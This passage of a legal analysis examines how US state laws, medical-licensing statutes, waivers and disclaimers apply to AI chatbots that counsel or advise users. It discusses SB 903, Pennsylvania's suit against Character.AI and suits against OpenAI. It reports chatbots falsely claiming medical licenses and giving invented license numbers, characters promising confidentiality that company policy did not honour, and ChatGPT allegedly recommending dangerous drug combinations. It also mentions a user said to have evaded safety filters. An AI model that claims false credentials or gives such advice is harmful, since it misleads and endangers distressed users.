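A company operating nationally has to comply with all of these laws. Lopopolo points out that a chatbot that follows Utah's disclosure rules can still violate Illinois law by providing therapy.

New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 5, 2025, requires a chatbot built to act as a friend or romantic partner to detect signs of self-harm and send the user to a crisis line. California's SB 243 similarly requires chatbot platforms to have a protocol for suicidal users. Neither law requires anyone to decide whether the chatbot was acting as a counselor.

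### One conversation under four laws

Whether a law applies because of what a product claims or what it does matters a lot for the man at midnight, whose general-purpose assistant has supported him for ten nights without calling itself a therapist.

Tennessee's law would not apply to the conversation, because neither the company nor the assistant claimed to be a mental health professional. It would not apply even if the man were seriously depressed and had stopped looking for other help.

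Nevada's law probably would not cover it either, because the company built the assistant for general use and made no claim about mental health care. Some companies, including OpenAI, have trained their assistants on answers written by clinicians, and a regulator could argue that they therefore built the product partly to deliver care. The company would reply that it was preparing for conversations that users would have anyway. The company's argument seems stronger, at least while the assistant's replies are meant to calm users and direct them to human help.

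The assistant probably meets neither of the two conditions in Utah's law. Its maker didn't build it for therapy-like conversation, and a reasonable person who also uses it for recipes and spreadsheets would not normally think they were starting therapy when they opened it. The second point gets weaker with each night of conversation. By the tenth night the man might well describe these talks as his therapy, but the test is what a reasonable user would think, so his own dependence may not be enough to meet it.

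Illinois's law is the most likely to cover the conversation. The state could argue that the assistant held a therapy conversation, since it tracked the man's symptoms and applied a technique that therapists use, and that asking whether he felt worse was an attempt to read his emotions. The company would answer that he was a user and not a client, that nobody had offered him therapy, and that slow breathing is ordinary self-help. A court could reasonably accept that answer for a single night's conversation. If the assistant had diagnosed depression and set him a treatment plan with weekly goals, the company's defense would be much weaker.

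Small changes to the conversation would reverse some of these results. If the man typed "be my therapist" and the assistant replied that it was a licensed psychologist, Tennessee's law and AB 489 would be directly relevant, even if the rest of the reply were harmless. Under a strict claimed-role standard, a false claim to be licensed can matter more than ten nights of counseling.

### How SB 903 changed

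California's SB 903, the bill with the exemptions for religious counseling and peer support, began close to a functional-role standard and ended by combining it with a standard based on what a product claims. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026. According to its official digest, the first version would have banned providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it.

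The April version's definition of "psychotherapeutic communication" included offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy, according to the Senate business committee's analysis. Read broadly, that could have covered ordinary conversation, such as the assistant's remark that the man's situation sounded exhausting. The final text dropped those three terms.

From June, SB 903's rule for chatbots offered to the public restricted what businesses could claim. Under the final text, a business could not "advertise or otherwise purport to offer psychotherapy services" when it provides them through companion chatbots. Claiming that the chatbot was a therapist or provided therapy would have broken the rule. The bill borrowed SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, a system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.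 A general-purpose assistant with a memory might fit that definition, but its maker would have broken this rule only by claiming to offer psychotherapy.

The bill kept the functional standard elsewhere. In July the Assembly committee noticed that an earlier draft restricted only a narrow set of AI uses, which implied that a business could hand psychotherapy entirely to AI. The amended bill allowed anyone providing or facilitating psychotherapy services to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, with limited exceptions. A clinic that replaced its counselors with a chatbot would have broken that rule, whatever it called the chatbot.

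The definitions determined whether the rule covered an app with no clinic behind it. Psychotherapy services were those "provided to" diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, which suggests that the provider's purpose mattered. Psychotherapeutic communication had to take place in a clinical or professional setting, and it did not include general wellness advice. The assistant at midnight would almost certainly have been outside the bill. An app that ran a full course of treatment for depression but never used the word "therapy" would have been a close case. Regulators would have pointed to the treatment, and the company to the lack of a clinical setting.

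The bill would have let AI speak directly to patients in therapy without a professional's approval if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the AI for that use and the AI complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Few products could have used this exception soon. The Assembly committee describes Woebot, a therapy chatbot with scripted replies whose consumer app served about 1.5 million people. Its maker closed the app in 2025 because of problems with FDA authorization and competition from large language models such as ChatGPT.

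SB 903 also showed how a ban on doing a clinician's work can conflict with a clinician's duties. A counselor has to assess a client's suicide risk, but the bill classed this as "triage or screening" and would have barred AI from doing it without a licensed professional's review and approval. It would also have restricted detecting emotions or mental states in connection with psychotherapy or screening.

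The final text let AI suggest that people talk to a licensed professional after they had openly expressed serious mental health concerns. It did not clearly allow the assistant to ask follow-up questions to distinguish a bad night from an emergency. Nevada's rules for schools raise a similar problem, because staff may not give AI a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. Legislators who worry that AI will assess risk poorly have a reason for such limits, but an assistant that never asks may miss someone who only hints at a plan.

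### Support, opposition and the veto

Three associations representing psychologists, family therapists and behavioral health providers sponsored SB 903 with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. They told the Assembly committee that AI tools lack clinical judgment and can't reliably recognize a crisis. They also named products whose marketing made them look like clinical care, including TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist." These groups know the work well, but their members have an economic interest in keeping it for license holders. Supporters without that interest included the California State PTA and Oakland Privacy.

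Technology and business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and the telehealth company Teladoc opposed the bill unless it was amended. The state's hospital and medical associations took the same position, calling part of the bill duplicative and warning that it would restrict AI tools that screen patients and direct them to the right care. The final version partly addressed that concern by allowing AI to schedule appointments and to score standard questionnaires, provided a licensed professional reviewed the results and the AI made no judgment from them.

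The licensing boards that would have enforced the bill took different positions on it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position, while the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) gives its position as support if amended. Both boards ordinarily punish violations by disciplining a license holder. A software company has no license, so they would have had to rely on injunctions and any other remedies existing law allowed.

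Legislators had few such doubts. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 39–0 in the Senate in May and 74–1 in the Assembly on August 30, followed by a 40–0 Senate vote to accept the Assembly's changes. Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which announced the result, said the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. That fairly described the January version, but by August the rule for companion chatbots covered only what a business advertised or purported to offer.

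Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026. LegiScan's history of the bill does not give his reasons, so the veto is poor evidence of which standard he prefers. He does not seem to object to regulating chatbots in general. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that on September 10 he signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits.

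The veto left California with AB 489 and the older licensing laws. The hospital and medical associations believe those laws already prohibit AI psychotherapy, but the Senate's privacy committee said mental health chatbots operate in a "legal gray area." If the associations are right, a company that treats depression with a chatbot is breaking the law now, whatever it calls the product. If the committee's description is more accurate, a company that avoids professional titles has a good chance of staying within the law until a court rules otherwise. Pennsylvania has already sued Character.AI under a medical licensing law that doesn't mention AI.

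### How a company can respond to rules about wording

The mental health app Earkick shows how easily a company can change its product's description. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist. It adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. Then, as states were passing their first laws, the company stopped using therapy and medical terms. Its website changed the chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care."

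This is one company, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the laws caused the change. The change still helped users somewhat, since someone who downloads a self-care chatbot is less likely to think it can replace a clinician. But a new description doesn't make the replies safer, and people who already relied on the app could keep using it as before. Under a law like Tennessee's, changing the wording could be all a company needs to do.

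Utah's approach, by contrast, gives the maker of a therapy app some reason to describe it accurately. A company that accepts that it runs a mental health chatbot must follow extra rules about disclosure and data, but it can also earn the licensing defense by filing a safety policy. If it calls the product something else, it might avoid those rules, but it would lose the defense. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has much less reason to call it a mental health chatbot, because the company can plausibly say it was never offering therapy.

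## Can a chatbot's maker be liable for practicing without a license?

State officials and private plaintiffs are trying to apply ordinary licensing laws to chatbots. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI's maker because a character claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Several users and families have sued OpenAI mainly over ChatGPT's advice, which they argue amounted to practicing medicine.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

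On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the state's Commonwealth Court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how one of the department's investigators opened a free account in Harrisburg, created a character to talk through, and searched the site for "psychiatry." From the many results he chose "Emilie," described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

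The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a license there too and gave a number that the department says is not a valid medical license number in the state.

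Pennsylvania had no chatbot law to use, as Spotlight PA (2026) noted, so the board relied on the state's Medical Practice Act. The act forbids practicing medicine, or offering to, without a license. At the board's request, a court can order a violator to stop, and the board does not have to show that anyone was hurt. This helps the state because the only "patient" whose conversation the petition describes is the state's own investigator. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) reports that the state wants an order stopping the company's chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery."

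The case is close to a pure test of the claimed-role standard because the chatbot did little of a psychiatrist's work in the conversation. It raised the possibility of depression and offered to do an assessment, but it didn't do one or prescribe anything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, the state argues that using the title "psychiatrist" to hold oneself out as authorized to practice medicine is itself unauthorized practice.

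Character.AI would not discuss the suit, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the site's characters are fictional, user-created, and meant for entertainment and role-play. The company also pointed to the disclaimers it puts in every chat. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition yet, so the state's claims remain allegations.

### Who made the false claim

The company's point about users is serious. By the state's own count, users have made more than 18 million characters on the site, and if one of them wrote Emilie's description, the company did not choose the title. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for content that other people supply, but not for content the site itself helped create.

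A user may have written Emilie's title, "Doctor of psychiatry," but the company's model generated the medical school, the seven years of practice and the license number during the conversation. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to text that a model generates, but on these facts the company has a better Section 230 defense for the title than for the license number.

Other companies' chatbots behave the same way. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), a Spotlight PA reporter listed symptoms to chatbots playing doctors and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when the reporter asked for one. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, which suggests that a company can prevent such claims.

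The test shows what these products can be made to do, but not how often they mislead anyone. Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who has just typed that is unlikely to believe the number. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie is more worrying because the character already existed and had more than 1,300 followers. It suggested that the reporter's symptoms might come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as "12345."

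Kindroid told White that its model invents a license number just as it would invent a fictional patient's history, to produce "plausible-sounding output that matches the role." That description of the technology is probably accurate, and it supports the role-play defense, since an actor who plays a surgeon is not practicing surgery. Character.AI could add that Pennsylvania's investigator was using a made-up character too. The state's best answer is that a television doctor, unlike the chatbot, does not ask viewers about their own symptoms and offer them an appointment.

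In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots, had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The consumer groups' complaint of June 2025 had named the same two platforms, according to *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license* (2025). Paxton relied on consumer protection law, which requires a state to show that a business misled people but not that a chatbot practiced a profession. The investigation doesn't establish that either company broke the law.

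### What the bankruptcy changes

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania's request for an order to protect the public probably falls within that exception. A family suing for damages would usually have to stop and file a claim alongside the company's other creditors.

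The sale of the platform may matter more than the freeze, because an order against the old company would do little good if a new owner operated the characters. In December the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reported a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and stated that the service would keep running. Pennsylvania could ask the court to bring the buyer into the case, or it could file a new petition based on fresh conversations. Either would take time, and if the buyer agreed to block characters from claiming to be licensed, the case could end without a decision on whether a chatbot's maker can practice medicine.

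### The suits over ChatGPT's advice

The claims against OpenAI focus much more on the chatbot's function. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, sued over his fatal overdose. According to their account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and later asked it about drugs. It refused to help at first, but the parents allege that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, tailoring its suggestions to the experience he wanted. They allege that on the day of the overdose it recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based supplement, and suggested he could add Benadryl.

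Nelson's parents argue that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses. Their argument depends on how specific and personal the advice was, so it doesn't require the chatbot to have given a false license number. They want damages and a court order making OpenAI pause its healthcare-related products.

In July Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, made a similar argument about a diagnosis. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. ChatGPT allegedly also gave him a personalized recovery plan and persuaded him he did not need medical care. Weeks later he had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers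 another California case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

The closest case to counseling is a suit that CBS News reported in fall 2026 in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. The allegation concerns advice about treatment, which is narrower than emotional support. Some plaintiffs use the language of licensing more loosely. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that a suit over the suicide of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man, describes ChatGPT as having become his "unlicensed therapist." That phrase describes how the relationship developed, but it does not by itself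 identify a law that OpenAI broke.

OpenAI said in response to the Nelson suit that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care," and that the company has improved responses in sensitive situations with experts' help. In the Winters case, OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. That would be a strong answer under a claimed-role standard, but it does not address the accusation under a functional standard, since anyone practicing medicine without a license is by definition not a doctor. Withdrawing the model may weaken the case for an order against OpenAI, but it would not undo a past injury.

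### Whether a company can "practice"

Licensing laws generally regulate what a "person" does, and an AI model isn't a legal person. Pennsylvania deals with this by suing the company for allowing its chatbot character to pose as a doctor. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) reads the Medical Practice Act as covering any "individual or entity." That reading extends existing law only slightly, because American law commonly treats corporations as persons, and many states already forbid companies to practice medicine through doctors they employ. Pennsylvania's case is new in that no human stands between the company and the patient.

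The harder question for OpenAI is whether tailored information counts as practice. The publisher of a medical encyclopedia does not practice medicine, even if a reader uses it to choose a drug. The plaintiffs can answer that the publisher doesn't read a person's test results and write a plan. But tailoring alone is a poor test. A web page that calculates a child's acetaminophen dose by weight also gives personal advice, and few people would call its owner an unlicensed doctor. A limit like the one in SB 903, which covered only services meant to diagnose or treat a disorder, would work better.

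By that measure, the conduct alleged in the Winters and epilepsy cases is much closer to practicing medicine than anything the assistant did for the man at midnight. He would have to rely on the much broader definition in California's psychology law.

The same problem arises in other professions. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it gave a woman faulty legal advice (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Practices Law Without A License, Insurer Alleges*). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warns businesses to expect scrutiny of both the credentials chatbots invent and replies that imply diagnosis, treatment or legal advice. Stopping chatbots from claiming professional titles would therefore remove only part of the risk.

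### What a licensing violation adds to a private lawsuit

Even if ChatGPT did practice medicine, an injured user may not be able to sue for that. Legislatures usually leave it to boards and prosecutors to enforce licensing laws. The Pennsylvania provision, for example, lets the medical board or a state commissioner ask for a court order and does not mention patients.

California plaintiffs have a partial way around this. Nelson's parents and Winters both invoke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge a business practice because it violates some other law. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can get only an injunction or the return of money. Someone who paid for a subscription might recover the fees, but the law doesn't compensate a family for a death. For damages, the plaintiffs depend on their other claims. These include product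 liability and, in Winters's case, negligent undertaking, which FindLaw lists among his allegations, neither of which requires a licensing violation.

Nelson's parents also rely on a California law against AI that appears to give medical advice from a licensed person. Bloomberg Law's description matches AB 489, the state's law on AI and professional titles. This claim appears to have two weaknesses. The reported allegations concern advice and include nothing about a claimed license. AB 489 also took effect seven months after May 31, 2025, the day ChatGPT allegedly recommended the Xanax, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. The parents may have a better chance of using the law to challenge what ChatGPT does now.

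A plaintiff could instead argue that breaking a licensing law proves negligence. Courts often accept this argument for safety rules, such as speed limits, when the violation caused the sort of harm the rule was meant to prevent. They have been more reluctant to accept it for licensing laws. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman sued an unlicensed chiropractor after she became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a license did not prove negligence, and that she had to show he had treated her without proper skill. A New York statute later changed this rule for the unlicensed practice of medicine, but the court's reasoning still fits the ChatGPT cases. Nelson allegedly died because of a dangerous recommendation, which would have been just as dangerous coming from a licensed doctor.

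If the chats are as his parents describe them, it may not be hard to show that the advice was bad, and the missing license would add little to that proof. The missing license could matter more to the standard of care. A judge who agreed that ChatGPT was practicing medicine would have a reason, under Section 299A of the Restatement, to compare its advice with a competent doctor's. OpenAI could still rely on that section's exception for people who make clear that they have less skill.

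## Can a disclaimer remove the duty?

Companies that offer AI assistants usually tell users somewhere that the product is not a doctor or a therapist. If this notice is part of a contract, it may waive the user's right to sue. It may also be evidence that the company deceived nobody, or that the user had no good reason to rely on the chatbot. Finally, it may change what users believe about the chatbot, but if they don't read or understand it, it protects only the company. Courts have said little about this effect on users' beliefs.

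### When online terms bind a user

A waiver has no effect unless the user agreed to it. American courts generally ask whether a company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its online terms and whether the user clearly accepted them. Someone who ticks a box marked "I agree" is usually bound, even if they read nothing, but someone who merely keeps using a site with a link to its terms at the foot of the page usually is not. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to enforce terms that two websites had mentioned in tiny gray type near a large "continue" button.

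Most assistants present their terms when people create an account, so the man at midnight has probably accepted them. A company would have more trouble proving that someone consented if they used a chatbot without signing up.

Minors can often cancel the terms even after accepting them. California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or personal representative can cancel instead. Companies reply that a teenager can't keep using a service while rejecting its conditions. A federal court in Illinois accepted that argument against young Facebook users in 2012, but the dispute was about where they could sue. The argument seems weaker when the user has died and the family wants nothing further from the service.

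### *Tunkl* and releases for important services

Some waivers fail even when an adult knowingly accepts them. The leading case in California is the state supreme court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963). When Hugo Tunkl was admitted to the UCLA Medical Center, a charitable research hospital, in 1956, he had to sign a form that released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over the conduct of two of its physicians, and his widow continued the case after he died.

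Tunkl was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read when he signed the release. A jury nevertheless found that he knew or should have known what it meant. The justices therefore had to decide whether to enforce a release that he had legally accepted, and they refused to do so.

The court relied on section 1668 of the Civil Code, which voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or violations of law. Earlier judges had disagreed about how the section applied to negligence, but they consistently refused to enforce releases that affected "the public interest." The court identified six features of such transactions, all present in the hospital's case, and held that a release can fail when only some are present.

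| Feature | The hospital | An assistant used for counseling |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | State law already regulated hospitals | Several states regulate AI therapy and companion chatbots, but fewer rules reach general-purpose assistants |
| The service is very important, and a practical necessity for some people | Patients needed the staff's particular skills | A strong argument for users with no other help, and a weak one for people who chat for fun |
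| The business offers the service to any member of the public who qualifies | It took anyone whose illness suited its research | Almost anyone can sign up, but the company denies offering counseling |
| The business has much greater bargaining strength | Patients could not negotiate or easily go elsewhere | Users cannot negotiate, though they can try another chatbot |
| It uses a standard contract and sells no extra protection against negligence | Patients had to accept the release to get in | Everyone gets the same terms, and a subscription ordinarily buys better features, not a right to sue |
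| The customer comes under the business's control | The patient was completely in the hospital's hands | The company controls the replies, but the user can close the app |

Necessity is probably the feature lawyers would dispute most. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) cites an expert's estimate that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot is the only help many of them can get. The company would answer that a shortage of therapists doesn't make its product as necessary as a hospital. It could also cite California decisions that enforced releases for parachuting and other recreation because those activities aren't necessities. That comparison suits a role-play platform better than an app sold for depression.

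The public-offer feature again raises the disagreement over whether an assistant's role depends on what it does or on what the company claims. The company plainly offers conversation to everyone, but it will deny offering counseling at all. A court would have to decide whether to accept that description or look at how people use the service.

Control is the plaintiff's weakest point, because an AI company doesn't confine its users, just as the pastors in *Nally* didn't confine the suicidal man they counseled. But a release can be invalid without having all six features, and two other parts of *Tunkl* help users. The justices held that charity patients deserve the same care as paying ones, which undercuts any argument that people on a free plan should expect less. The hospital also argued that research medicine had no settled standards. The justices answered that patients would still have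 to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect the experimental nature of the work. A court could give a similar answer to an AI company that argues its technology is too new for liability.

A California court would therefore probably refuse to enforce a therapy app's waiver. For a general-purpose assistant, the outcome is uncertain and would depend heavily on whether the judge considered the service to be counseling or conversation. In either case, the company could not count on a waiver to cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care, because the California Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that such releases are generally unenforceable.

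But striking down a waiver does not create a duty. Everyone in *Tunkl* accepted that a hospital owes its patients care. If a court followed *Nally* and held that an AI company had no duty to prevent a user's suicide, the company would win that part of the case even without a waiver.

### OpenAI's terms of use in the Raine case

OpenAI has used its terms as a defense against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a November 2025 filing described by Asianet Newsable, the company cited terms that restrict use by people under 18 and prohibit content about suicide or self-harm. It also cited users' agreement to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

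In the filing, OpenAI also made arguments that didn't depend on a contract. It denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also accused him of disguising his intentions to get around its safety filters.

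The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act," in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025).

The "sole risk" clause is an attempted waiver, so *Tunkl* and Raine's age both count against it. The rules about age and self-harm support a different argument, that Raine misused the product. Misuse usually excuses a manufacturer only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI has since published estimates of how many users talk about suicide. A flat ban on writing about suicide would also be strange, because OpenAI trained the product to answer suicidal people, and those who obeyed the ban would never see the crisis-line message. OpenAI could much more easily defend a narrower rule against asking for help to self-harm, and proof that Raine evaded the filters could lead a jury to reduce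 the damages.

A company that relies on an age restriction will struggle to call a 16-year-old an unexpected user if it also rates its app as suitable for young teenagers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that their complaints criticize the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app.

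The evidence about the 100 referrals seems more useful to OpenAI than any of the clauses because it bears directly on whether the company took care. A jury could still decide that good advice in some messages didn't make up for dangerous help in others. Raine is among the cases coordinated before one judge in San Francisco, and no ruling on the terms-of-use defense has appeared. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* says the families there are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

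### Warnings as evidence about reliance

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings helped the company without waiving anyone's rights. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

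The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms also warned that ChatGPT's output could be inaccurate. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and found within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

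OpenAI also won because Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done and admitted that he suffered no harm. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if general disclaimers were enough, suits like this would be pointless. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, sees the result more favorably, saying it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults.

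More than a year before the *Walters* ruling, Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travelers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline refused applications made after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated this policy.

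In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal member found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

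In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether they would have worked, and the case doesn't show that disclaimers fail. The decision also doesn't bind American courts. It differs from *Walters* mainly in what each person had reason to know. Riehl had received warnings about the very task he had set, and he had the original document. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own refund policy, and nothing in the exchange suggested that the answer might be wrong.

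A distressed user is in a different position from both men. He can't consult a document to find out whether breathing exercises are enough for his depression, and a general warning about mistakes doesn't help him spot one. The comparison with *Moffatt* is close, though, when a chatbot describes itself, because a company knows whether its chatbot has a license and whether it keeps conversations private, just as Air Canada knew its refund policy.

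### The overall impression

Regulators can act against a misleading product without proving that anyone relied on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, asks whether a company's claims or practices are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers the overall impression, so a headline may be deceptive even if the fine print is accurate.

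In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the defendants mailed small checks that looked like refunds or rebates. Anyone who cashed one was signed up for internet service, as the small print on the back disclosed. A federal appeals court still found the mailing deceptive, because the small print, though truthful, had not corrected the impression that the checks were refunds or rebates.

If a company aims its claims at a particular group, such as children or terminally ill people, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand them. The claims made for an app advertised to people with depression would therefore have to be clear to a reasonable person with depression. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its audience is broader, unless it also promoted the assistant for emotional support.

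The eight attorneys general make a similar argument under their own states' laws. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and also that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable." OpenAI can point to its warnings about errors, but the states can reply that parents heard the reassurance and never read the warnings. These suits don't require a court to decide whether ChatGPT acted as a counselor.

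### Do disclaimers change what users believe?

Chatbots include far fewer medical disclaimers in their replies than they once did. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested several generations of models with 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the replies for statements that the output was no substitute for professional advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3 percent of answers to the questions in 2022 and just under 1 percent in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to about 1 percent in 2025. The researchers did not count notices shown elsewhere on the screen, and companies have since replaced the models they tested.

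Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article written from the plaintiffs' side, criticizes ChatGPT for greeting users with an invitation to ask anything and no warning. It also reports the Raine family's claim that warnings would have led parents to monitor their children's use and made Adam more skeptical. Plaintiffs who argue this have to accept that a good warning can work, which gives companies that do warn users a better defense.

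Experiments suggest that a short statement can change how much people trust a chatbot, though not always as much as its author intends. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it. People who believed it cared rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic. But 88 percent of those told it was caring believed this, compared with only 44 percent of those told it was manipulative. If users discount other unflattering statements about a chatbot in the same way, a disclaimer will have less effect than an equally prominent favorable claim.

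Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a simpler effect in two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read identical medical advice with different labels, and rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved. Neither study followed people who had confided in a chatbot for weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether a notice still affects users days after they read it.

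A chatbot can also contradict its own disclaimer, as Hengesbach and Winters found when they evaluated five Character.AI therapy characters for two consumer groups. Each chat opened with a notice that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional," but the notice disappeared once the conversation began. An instruction to treat everything as fiction remained under the text box. Yet one character's profile described it as a licensed therapist, and all five characters promised confidentiality. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," although Character.AI's policies allowed the company to use and distribute what people typed.

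The evaluation could not show whether real users would believe the promises, but it showed why counting disclaimers is a poor way to judge a product. A direct answer to a personal question is probably more persuasive than a standard disclaimer. The "Emilie" character in Pennsylvania's lawsuit claimed to have a medical license on a site with disclaimers in every chat.

Legislators have mostly responded with more reminders. Utah requires one after a week without use, and New York requires companion chatbots to repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that these rules may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Most users already know that they are talking to software, and some confide in it for that reason. For someone who feels that nobody else will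 listen, a reminder that the listener isn't real could make the loneliness worse.

This warning rests on reasoning, and it would take a trial with distressed users to show how often it comes true, but it is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of notice. Telling people at sign-up what the product can't do carries little of this risk. Interrupting with "I am only an AI" when someone has just described a plan to die could carry a lot, especially if the message offers no human to contact.

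### Disclaimers under the two standards

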